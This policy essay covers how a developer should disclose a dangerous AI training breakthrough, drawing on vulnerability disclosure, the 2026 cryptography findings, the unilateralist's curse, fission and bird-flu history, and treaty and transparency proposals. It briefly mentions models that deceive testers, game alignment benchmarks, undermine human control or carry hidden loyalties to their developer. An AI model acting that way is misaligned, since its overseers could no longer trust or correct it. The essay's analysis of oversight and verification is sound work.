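Several of the framework's safeguards concern who may receive the information. A government body should be able to keep secrets, understand the reports, act on them and remain impartial. Kolt and colleagues accept that governments will have to develop these qualities, and suggest sending reports on different subjects to different agencies. Independent experts also need strong security and knowledge that officials lack.

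Developers would receive information only if they also contributed it, which would give companies a reason to take part. Participants would not see one another's commercially sensitive development information.

Under the framework, only the government would receive the method behind the 30-fold gain, because it is a training technique. Both the government and participating rivals would receive evidence that the resulting model could find unknown software flaws. But the two kinds of information are hard to separate. If the developer reported that a model had reached this ability with 3.3×10²⁴ operations, a rival that knew the old method needed 10²⁶ could calculate the gain. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge a similar overlap with alignment methods, which can make a model both safer and more capable, but they don't propose a precise boundary.

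The framework may also give officials more information than they need. If each person who knows the method again has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, adding ten officials to the three researchers and two examiners would raise the chance of a leak from about 10 to 26 per cent. For a dangerous breakthrough, giving the regulator only the size of the gain and an examiner's confirmation would be safer.

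Under reciprocity, a careless developer that shares nothing would receive no warning, even though its models may most need better safeguards. A sensible exception would be to tell such a developer what precautions to take without revealing the discovery.

### The comparison with software flaws

Computer security has an established form of restricted disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program first tells only the company that makes it, gives the company time to write a patch, and then publishes the details. If the same flaw affects many companies' products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all of the companies.

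A deadline keeps the company from ignoring the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the company has not fixed the flaw by then, the team publishes the details. In 2025 Project Zero also began publicly naming the affected product within about a week of a report, without describing the flaw. Other companies that build on the product then know to expect a patch.

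The practice of giving a software vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it suits an algorithmic breakthrough badly, because no vendor owns the problem and no patch can remove it. Publishing a software flaw does much less harm once most users have installed the patch, but a training method is just as useful to an attacker after 90 days as on the first day. Threatening to publish it would therefore put the public at risk without giving anyone the means to fix the problem.

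The finder's interests also differ, because a developer that discovers a better training method profits from secrecy and so wants a long delay before disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in another company's product usually gains nothing by keeping it secret for years.

Some of the procedure could still work. A developer could report that a method exists long before anyone decides whether to share the details, and a coordinator could notice when two developers report the same method. A deadline could require a decision rather than publication. After 90 days, for example, the regulator might have to either give written reasons for extending the secrecy or share the details more widely.

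### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

Two AI companies recently restricted disclosure of findings about algorithms outside AI. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They limited access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates.

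The public had already heard parts of the story. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government systems and collects foreign intelligence, called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The two companies say these methods don't share the weaknesses. The NSA cited discoveries by AI companies without naming them. Eight technology companies supported the call. Officials said the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

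*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusion that followed the NSA's call to adopt post-quantum standards quickly. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on those standards, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. People were therefore urged to adopt the standards just after hearing that they might have a weakness. Even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Bitcoin's price fell sharply and cybersecurity shares jumped.

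Anyone who knew beforehand could have profited from those price movements, so a plan for restricted disclosure should forbid recipients from trading on the news. It should also include an agreed public statement, since the government and the companies issued their coordinated reassurances only after several days of alarm.

*AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) points out that the companies did not say which algorithms were affected, what an attack would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer. But others soon narrowed down which algorithms might be affected. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on 2 December that his company had received a briefing and couldn't share all the details. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that he still advised organisations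 to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. Those two methods secure much of the web and online banking.

According to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), the New York Times had reported by 8 December that the weakness was in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography and that attackers would not need a quantum computer to exploit it. Within a week of the NSA's warning, outsiders had a good idea of where to look. A similar hint about a training method could save rivals months of searching.

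The disclosure could still help defenders because a replacement already existed. Users of the old cryptography can reduce their exposure by switching, even if they never learn how the attack works. Google's Chrome will stop trusting one common type of elliptic-curve key in website certificates in March 2027, and Cloudflare has moved its target for the full transition from 2029 to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

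Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned no other government in their statement, although people around the world rely on the same cryptography. The NSA publicly advised a change that should help those people too, but a government told first could have kept the weakness secret and used it for spying.

### Anthropic's redactions and OpenAI's loss record

Anthropic also restricted what METR could publish about AI's effect on the company's research. It described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since evidence that a particular tool or practice speeds up model training could help a rival speed up its own. But Anthropic also benefits commercially when rivals know less, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

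METR could at least say whether any of its findings depended significantly on the missing information. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Lorica notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show how much wording can matter when a developer discloses only the size of a speed-up. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version says that AI made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall speed-up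 was greater than two.

METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". Someone who read only the public wording might have guessed 1.3. A developer that reports the size of a gain should therefore give a number and a range, not just say that it falls below a threshold.

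An evaluator can judge whether a company's redactions are justified. In a 2025 pilot, METR read an Anthropic risk report with and without redactions and commented briefly on the company's choices. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, which relied substantially on private evidence. In that review, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

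In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) criticises relying on judgements that outsiders can't examine. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She argues that people can't develop safety standards under these conditions if the evidence stays hidden. Her objection applies more strongly to claims about what a method enables than to claims about how much it improves efficiency, because compute and loss are easier to define and measure.

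OpenAI was more open in November, when it published its record of pretraining loss. Mowshowitz reports that Pachocki acknowledged this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered the need for shared safety measures more urgent. METR used the record to measure the recent acceleration in pretraining, and anyone else could check the calculation, although the record doesn't explain how the company trained its models.

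Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted by Mowshowitz, suspects that METR's unredacted report contains similar data for Anthropic, though he has no inside information. If he is right, Anthropic withheld information because it might help rivals, then published some of it within weeks when it answered Pachocki with its own loss curve. Competitors' disclosures can change what is worth keeping secret, so a developer should review its redactions regularly.

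OpenAI's example is less informative about what a developer would do with a sudden, dangerous discovery. The company chose what to publish, and the figures described progress across a series of models rather than a single method that a rival could copy.

### Who may overrule the finder

OpenAI decided for itself to publish its losses, and Anthropic had the right to redact METR's work. In the cryptography case, the two companies consulted the US government, but they haven't said who would have decided if they had disagreed. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, publicly reminded frontier developers of their commitments under the White House Accord, but those commitments are voluntary.

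A developer may want to keep a discovery secret while a regulator wants to warn others, or the developer may want to warn others while its government wants to keep the discovery for itself. These disagreements need different solutions. A regulator with the power to demand information would help with the first, but a government with the power to forbid disclosure could make the second worse.

An agreement made before the search could require the developer, within 24 hours of finding a dangerous gain, to tell a named regulator how large it is and what it enables. The developer would have no veto. The outside examiners would keep the method confidential unless they decided the regulator needed it, for example because the new models failed in ways that officials couldn't otherwise understand. If the regulator did nothing, the examiners could take the same limited information to a legislative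 committee.

Such an agreement would stop a developer from suppressing the news, but it would leave the final decision within one country, whose legislators might share their government's wish to keep an advantage. Letting an international body hear appeals would protect other countries better, but an appeal would also reveal to rival governments that the discovery exists. The companies and governments involved have not agreed on who should make the decision.

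## Deciding whether and how much to publish

A team that has warned a regulator still has to decide what to tell everyone else. Nobody can withdraw a method once it is public. Secrecy is easier to reverse, but while it lasts, others can't use the method to build cheaper AI, and outside researchers can't check whether it works as the team believes.

### What attackers and defenders gain

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for judging whether publishing a piece of research would cause more misuse than it prevents, by comparing what attackers and defenders would each gain from it.

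Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or heard it from one another, or if they can't use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without expensive equipment or years of training.

The people who gain most from publication have enough skill and money to use a finding but not enough to make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". In the earlier example, a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations and a new method makes training 30 times more efficient. At 2025 prices, the method would cut the cost of training from about $67 million to about $2.2 million. A group with $10 million could then afford the model, but a group with $100,000 still could not. A group with $1 billion could already have trained it, but the method would let it train a stronger one.

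Publication may give defenders a warning, or details that help them design a protection. A warning is worth little if they already knew about the danger. A protection also has to be possible, and cheap enough for everyone at risk to adopt. Software flaws often meet both conditions, because programmers can write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. But when in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Some details, such as the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge, don't help defenders at all.

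Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. One reason is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no patch can stop people from relying on voices to recognise colleagues. Detection software helps only partly. In tests of Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, discarding the articles its detector caught left a set that was harder to detect.

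The framework mainly covers deliberate misuse and leaves out benefits such as economic growth and better science, so a finding could do badly on it and still be worth publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude a common argument for publishing, that it does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, since otherwise every group could use the same excuse. This is sensible when researchers only vaguely believe that others are close, but less convincing when a rival's paper is about to be published, because withholding the same result then protects nobody.

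### Why the answer depends on the method

Two hypothetical methods show how the framework can give different answers. The first makes training 30 times more efficient and does nothing else. The second makes training only three times more efficient but also produces models whose inner workings are much easier to understand, so testers can see when a model is deceiving them.

| | Efficiency only | Easier to understand |
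|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain | Dangerous models at a thirtieth of the compute | Dangerous models at a third of the compute |
| What defenders gain from the recipe | Cheaper defensive models | A way to find hidden faults in their own models |
| When attackers would reach the same cost anyway, if algorithms improve threefold a year | In about 3 years | In about 1 year |
| Whether defenders would find it anyway | The largest developers probably would | Some might never look for it |
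| Whether a fix exists | Only indirect ones, such as lower thresholds | The method is a partial fix for hidden faults |

A regulator can reset a compute threshold knowing only the size of the efficiency gain, so publishing the recipe behind it adds little to the public's defences. Publishing the second method would help defenders more, because developers need to know how it works to check their models with it. It would also hasten the danger less than publishing the efficiency recipe.

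In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe extend their framework to accidents, where the concern is careless users instead of attackers, and researchers can often fix the technology itself. Most of the second method's benefit is in preventing accidents. It would help a developer that wants a safe model, but a malicious group could take the efficiency gain and ignore everything the method revealed.

Even so, the finder may not need to publish the second method. If only a handful of companies train the most dangerous models, the finder could tell them privately and get much of the benefit. But publication would also let universities look for mistakes and smaller developers build safer models. If the method's parts can be separated, the finder could publish the part that makes models easier to understand and withhold the part that makes them cheaper.

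### Between full publication and silence

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profit groups, lists several ways to release research without publishing everything at once. Most of them only delay misuse or make it harder, and the organisation doesn't expect them to prevent it permanently.

The simplest option is to delay publication. A team can set a publication date in advance, wait for an event such as the completion of a safeguard, or agree to reconsider on a certain date. The delay helps only if someone uses the time to prepare, and a competitor may launch a similar system in the meantime without any safeguards. A team could also decide to publish once another group is close to publishing, but if two groups both adopted that rule, a false rumour could cause both to publish.

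Researchers who delay publication can also lose credit for a discovery. The Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string of characters calculated from its text. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the hash, but when the paper appears, anyone can confirm that it matches. A laboratory that published hashes only for dangerous findings would reveal each time that it had made one, so it would have to publish them for ordinary papers too.

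A team can also publish results without methods, as OpenAI did with its pretraining losses. This keeps the methods secret, and the 13 figures it released were still enough for Cotra and Denain to measure the company's acceleration. However, outsiders can't reproduce the results or tell whether a different explanation fits them better.

News of success also tells others that a search is worthwhile. Suppose a laboratory could spend $10 million looking for a method that would be worth $100 million to it. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the method exists and, if it does, a 30 per cent chance of finding it. The expected return is

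0.2 × 0.3 × $100 million = $6 million,

so the search isn't worth the money. Then a rival announces that it has found such a method. The expected return rises to $30 million, although the rival has revealed nothing about how the method works. Raschka took OpenAI's record as confirmation that pretraining had not reached a plateau, and a company that had been unsure whether to invest more in pretraining could draw the same conclusion. The Partnership on AI warns that merely announcing a new level of capability can sometimes be dangerous.

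Publishing a method without its code mainly keeps it from less skilled users. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that skilled groups can rebuild code from a paper, while trained weights are most useful to people who can't afford the training. They also expect publication without code to prompt further work that makes the method easier to use. This protection has weakened since their 2020 paper, because AI agents now write much of the code at leading companies and could also help less skilled groups rebuild code from papers. A team could still release code that runs on one chip and withhold the version that works on hundreds.

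Giving vetted researchers access lets outsiders look for errors without informing the public. But somebody has to choose the researchers, and anyone can claim to be working on defences. Strict selection may lead people who are left out to complain of gatekeeping, but if many people are admitted, the secret will probably not last. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the method in a year, as assumed earlier, sharing it with 50 researchers gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one leak within a year.

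The finder could instead give people online access to a model trained with the method. Users would get some of the method's benefit, and the finder could limit how much each person used the model. Rivals could still train their own models on its answers, and the model would first need the same safety review as any other release.

All partial releases rely on the finder to judge correctly which details are safe. The Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical case in which an organisation publishes the parts of a system it considers harmless, and a student uses them to work out the rest and makes it public.

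### The unilateralist's curse

When more than one group has the same finding and any of them can publish it alone, whether it gets published depends on the group most optimistic about its safety. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that five groups have found the same dangerous method. Each group assesses it independently and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, in which case it publishes. The chance that at least one group publishes is

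1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41,

or 41 per cent. With ten groups it would be 65 per cent. Nobody in this example is reckless, since every group gets the answer right nine times out of ten.

The remedy is to decide jointly, although a strict rule for doing so makes it more likely that a harmless finding will be kept secret. The next table assumes that each group also has a 10 per cent chance of judging a harmless finding dangerous.

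| Rule for five groups | A dangerous finding becomes public | A safe finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If safe and dangerous findings are equally common, requiring all five groups to agree is better than a majority vote only if wrongly publishing does more than about 47 times as much harm as wrongly withholding. A ratio that high is plausible for a method that could help a small group kill many people, but probably not for a modest gain in efficiency.

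A joint decision has other drawbacks. The groups have to find one another without revealing the discovery. More people learn the secret, and meetings take time. A joint decision also helps less if the groups are likely to miss the same dangers. If all five rely on the same safety test and it misses the danger, they will all vote to publish. A group that loses the vote can still publish unless someone has the legal power to stop it.

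Groups that can't talk to each other can still be more cautious. To keep the total risk to 10 per cent, each of the five would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2 per cent. A group that suspects others have had the same finding for some time should also ask why none of them has published it, since they may have noticed a danger that the group missed.

### What developers do

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text, but withheld the trained weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It released the larger versions in stages, ending with the largest in November, and called the process "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

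In August, two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the largest model. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws. The comparison overlooks the fact that a software company uses that month to produce a patch. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay, saying that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a model, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

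OpenAI had publicly described how it built GPT-2, so the students needed only compute and some engineering skill to replicate it. Releasing weights in stages can slow down people who lack either, but it doesn't keep a dangerous training method secret if the accompanying paper describes it. When OpenAI released the largest model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that doesn't show whether the delay helped or the original fear was exaggerated.

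The debate over GPT-2 encouraged efforts to agree on norms. The Partnership on AI produced a white paper with six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. On its website, the Partnership encourages organisations to review risky work before publication and to let low-risk work through quickly. It also proposes a pool of outside advisers, including security experts and social scientists, who would sign confidentiality agreements. The scheme is voluntary, and following it may put researchers at a disadvantage. A conference might reject their paper because they withheld data, or a talented graduate might choose an employer that lets everyone publish.

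Commercial secrecy has since had more influence than these norms. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the changes as a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current DeepMind researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," referring to work that Google researchers had published in 2017.

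Former staff also described decisions that had little to do with protecting methods. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, by their account, the company held back work showing that Google's own models performed poorly, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. An internal review can therefore suppress safety information along with dangerous methods. The Partnership on AI had warned that a company might present protecting its intellectual property as social responsibility.

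Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, an early statement still on its website, gives safety as the reason for a similar policy. The company generally doesn't publish research that makes AI more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The policy explicitly covers research that makes language models more efficient. Anthropic also tries to be careful about demonstrations, since even without a paper, a product can reveal what is possible. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

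The statement separates this work from research on alignment and on understanding models, which it doesn't restrict in the same way. The boundary is hard to draw. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research, for example, but acknowledges that it also generates economic value. A method that made models both cheaper to train and easier to understand would belong in both categories, and the policy doesn't specify which should take priority.

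OpenAI usually reveals little about how it builds its models. For GPT-5.6 in 2026, it did not disclose the number of parameters, architecture, training data or methods, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. It has been more open about results since Pachocki published its losses, and Mowshowitz wants Google and every other frontier developer to do the same. He would accept figures that outsiders can't compare between companies, because even the trend within one company's models would be informative.

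These practices suggest that a frontier developer would probably keep a large algorithmic breakthrough secret for commercial reasons, even if it didn't consider the breakthrough dangerous. But those reasons can change, and a company that is behind its rivals may publish to attract users and researchers. Many companies that release open-weight models describe their methods in detail. Universities, small companies and safety organisations are also more likely to publish, and few of them have a formal way to decide when they shouldn't.

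### Whether safety researchers should publish

Some alignment researchers want their colleagues to stop publishing insights about AI almost entirely. They argue that hardly any findings help only with safety. A technique for seeing inside a model, for example, may also show its developers how to make it more capable. Capabilities researchers are far more numerous and have far more money, so they are likely to get more use out of anything public. Supporters of this view also think safety research has more steps that must happen one after another than capabilities research does, which makes lost time harder to recover.

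They think repeating an idea can be risky even if it is already public, because people who had ignored it may then notice it. Calling the idea dangerous may make it more attractive. They would discuss insights privately with trusted colleagues and accept that this slows safety research.

Their critics reply that secrecy would severely damage the research it is meant to protect. People think better when others can correct them, and researchers who are afraid of discovering something dangerous may avoid whole subjects. A small trusted circle would soon have too many findings to judge, and it would exclude most of the people who might make the next advance. If only the experts of 2012 had been allowed to know about deep learning, the field would have lost nearly everyone who has contributed since. Capabilities researchers would still publish openly and build on one another's work, so safety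 research could fall further behind.

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, also supports publishing safety methods in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He hopes that other companies will adopt the methods Anthropic publishes and that detailed public analysis of risks will improve oversight. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He accepts that it works best if Anthropic is the leading company, and that Anthropic being ahead also speeds up the field.

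The critics also doubt that most insights are dangerous. AI researchers have more ideas than they can test, and most ideas fail, so a frontier developer gains most from learning which ones work. This is a good reason to let people discuss untested ideas, but it counts against publishing the results of a successful search, because they would give developers a method already tested at several sizes, with measured gains.

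One compromise is to compare a finding with the research that other people will publish anyway. Suppose future AI research will produce, on average, one unit of safety progress for every ten units of capability progress. A finding that adds one unit of safety and five of capability would improve the balance, while one that adds one unit of safety and 20 of capability would worsen it. Nobody knows how to measure either kind of progress well enough to apply this rule in close cases, but it can still help in extreme ones, such as the 30-fold method, which clearly fails because it does nothing for safety.

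Another compromise is to publish a mildly risky finding without publicising it. Few people would notice it among thousands of papers, and interested safety researchers could still read it. This might work for a small insight, but AI agents that can search the whole literature make it less reliable.

Researchers also get little feedback on these decisions. They may never learn who used a harmful insight they published, or what their harmless work would have contributed had they not kept it secret for years. Consulting a few people outside the project before publishing is therefore worthwhile, even when no formal group exists.

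### Fission research in 1939–40

Physicists faced a similar choice early in 1939, soon after the discovery that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split other atoms, a chain reaction would be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist in New York, asked his colleagues there and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris to keep their measurements secret. The New York physicists were prepared to wait, but Joliot-Curie's group doubted that secrecy would hold and published in March and April. The New York groups then published too. Before the end of April, German physicists who had read the French work had alerted two ministries in Berlin.

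One refusal ended the agreement, even though it involved only a few laboratories whose leaders could write to each other. An informal agreement among thousands of AI groups would be much weaker.

American physicists had more success in 1940, when they involved the journals. A committee reviewed papers on fission, and editors postponed the sensitive ones but recorded when they had received them, so the authors kept their credit. Louis Turner's 1940 paper suggesting how ordinary uranium could yield a new material for chain reactions was not published until 1946. But the system had gaps, and in June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed the discovery of neptunium, a step on the way to plutonium, which led British scientists to protest. The same approach would catch fewer papers in AI, because researchers usually post their work online before any editor sees it.

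Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite was suitable for a reactor. German researchers later tested graphite that contained impurities, got a discouraging result and chose heavy water, which was much scarcer. Historians disagree about how much the missing paper mattered. If it mattered, withholding one technical detail can slow a rival that already knows the goal is possible.

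But ceasing to publish can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. An AI laboratory that publishes regularly on a subject and then stops may raise similar suspicions. A company that never publishes its training methods runs less of this risk, because it is silent whether or not it has found anything.

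### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier described his result at a conference that September. In December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the main conclusions but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. The board proposed sharing those details privately with officials and researchers who needed them.

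No system existed for choosing those people or sending them the information, and governments didn't create one in time. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu researchers, favoured full publication after a delay. The advisory board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its position, by a unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

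An AI team that plans to share a method only with vetted researchers should therefore choose those researchers, agree on terms and prepare a secure place to work before it has anything to share. The flu teams also began their experiments without an agreed publication plan. By the time the board gave its advice, the work was complete and news of it was public. The written approval for an algorithmic search could include a publication rule, so that researchers know before they join that they may never be able to publish.

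The dispute did not settle the question for biology. The Partnership on AI notes that in 2018 a journal published a method for synthesising horsepox, despite fears among microbiologists that the method could help someone recreate smallpox.

The flu papers could also help defenders, because health workers who knew the mutations could look for them in wild birds and poultry. Hiding the mutations therefore had a downside for public health. Hiding a recipe that only makes AI cheaper would not have that downside.

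## Laws and agreements that could forbid or require publication

A developer that finds a better training method can usually decide whether to publish it. Some people want governments to forbid publication, and others want them to require it. Both groups worry about a method so efficient that a small team could train a dangerous model without anyone noticing.

### The argument for a ban

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. On the book's website, *Why a research ban?* argues that if a paper as influential as the one that introduced the transformer let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware, governments would need much harsher measures to prevent superintelligence, and those measures would fail sooner. It therefore proposes making it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms.

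They admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through underground networks. But they guess that a ban would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies. Police and intelligence agencies would pursue the rest as seriously as they pursue people who try to enrich uranium in a garage.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects a smaller effect. He guesses that making frontier AI research itself a crime would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. If the number is 30,000, the website's figure implies that 30 of them would be undeterred, while Scher's implies that as much work would continue as 300 to 3,000 of them do now. Neither guess is based on data, and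 Scher calls his own speculative.

A ban on publication alone would have little effect on frontier developers, the companies that matter most, because they already keep their best methods secret. It would mainly restrict what universities and companies that release open-weight models can publish. The leading developers could continue searching with less competition. To slow the search, governments would have to restrict research as well.

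### The plan for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, proposes such restrictions as part of a worldwide halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments first to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop frontier AI development on demand. Even people who see no need for a halt now might want that option. The halt could last decades, until researchers had good grounds to believe that work could resume safely. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits.

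*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. This is the agreement Forethought discusses, which would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

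The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. New ways of training one model across many scattered computers might be banned for the second reason. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for this. They want both the United States and China to take part because if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

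The limits on chips and on research depend on each other. If each of the 16 permitted chips sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would perform 10²² operations in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. If someone published a method that made training 100 times more efficient, the 18-day run would produce a model as capable as one that previously took five years. An unmonitored owner of 16 chips could then match the strongest model that the treaty was meant to allow.

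### Detecting forbidden research

A breach of a publication ban is easy to detect because the paper is public. But by then anyone may have copied the method, so punishment can only deter future breaches. An unpublished idea leaves far less evidence. Scher considers clusters of fewer than eight H100s effectively undetectable, and a cluster that small was enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's survey. The draft treaty would not monitor such clusters anyway.

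Scher therefore lists 28 possible ways to gather other evidence, some of which are not ready to use. Several rely on people who know about a secret project. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties resulting from their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could offer similar rewards for reporting secret AI research, and asylum for the whistleblower's family. They could also interview researchers or run sting operations in which an agent pretends to recruit for a covert project.

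Inspectors could watch known AI companies more closely. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI treaty could similarly place auditors in companies. An AI system could scan a company's code and report to the auditors only whether it contains forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets. At least five employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no such research was under way. Auditors could also test each new model for gains in ability that its developer can't explain.

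These measures work better against companies than against a state that hides its own project. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no member has ever done so. Lone academics are also hard to find. Scher expects them to make progress slowly or through a new kind of algorithm, if at all, and the second route is the dangerous one if Byrnes is right about brain-like AI.

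Covert work becomes easier to detect when researchers try to prove that a method works at scale, because they need many more chips. A halt would therefore be better at preventing large candidate models than at preventing the first discovery. AI agents are easier to copy and hide than human researchers, although monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections.

### Compulsory openness in AI 2040

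The *AI 2040* plan, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would have governments require publication. Under its main proposal, Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. The plan considers four regimes for handling research and recommends the first. The last column gives its estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak.

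| Regime | What may leave the research data centre | Algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all code, documents, experiments and algorithms | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Model weights bound for secure data centres that serve users, reports approved by both governments, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only the model weights, while researchers and auditors stay on site | About 14% |
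| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale research stops | No new progress to leak |

Total research transparency would still keep model weights private. The research data centre would store them, along with some training data and some settings, in a database that no person could view directly. Everything else would go into a second database, from which anyone could request material. Capping outgoing data at about one megabyte a second would protect the weights. Users would bid for a share of that capacity, and the public would get a free copy of whatever those users sent out. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the data centre and run experiments on unfinished models.

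The leak estimates are very rough. The planners say they aren't security experts and would like specialists to produce better ones. Some progress wouldn't leak even under total transparency, because it consists of large datasets that never leave the building. Almost half would leak under filtered transparency, because researchers go home knowing the methods. Algorithmic security would prevent that by keeping researchers on site without outside contact, under conditions even stricter than the RAND framework's top security level. The planners think that protecting algorithms from the most capable states is incredibly difficult.

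A shutdown comes closest to MIRI's proposal. Inspectors could verify a shutdown using declarations of computing power and visits to data centres, without reading anyone's code.

### Why the planners prefer openness

The planners fear bad regulation more than covert projects. Governments would have to decide which methods to allow and whether a developer's safety case was sound. If the evidence stayed secret, officials would have to rely on advice from the companies they were regulating. Publication would let independent researchers find mistakes in a safety case and let courts and legislators check whether officials apply the rules fairly.

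Openness could also make cheating harder. A company might learn what a small team of auditors usually checks, but it could hardly predict what thousands of outsiders would look for in its records. They could also look for hidden loyalties, where a model has been trained to secretly serve its developer or a government. And many more alignment researchers could study the latest models.

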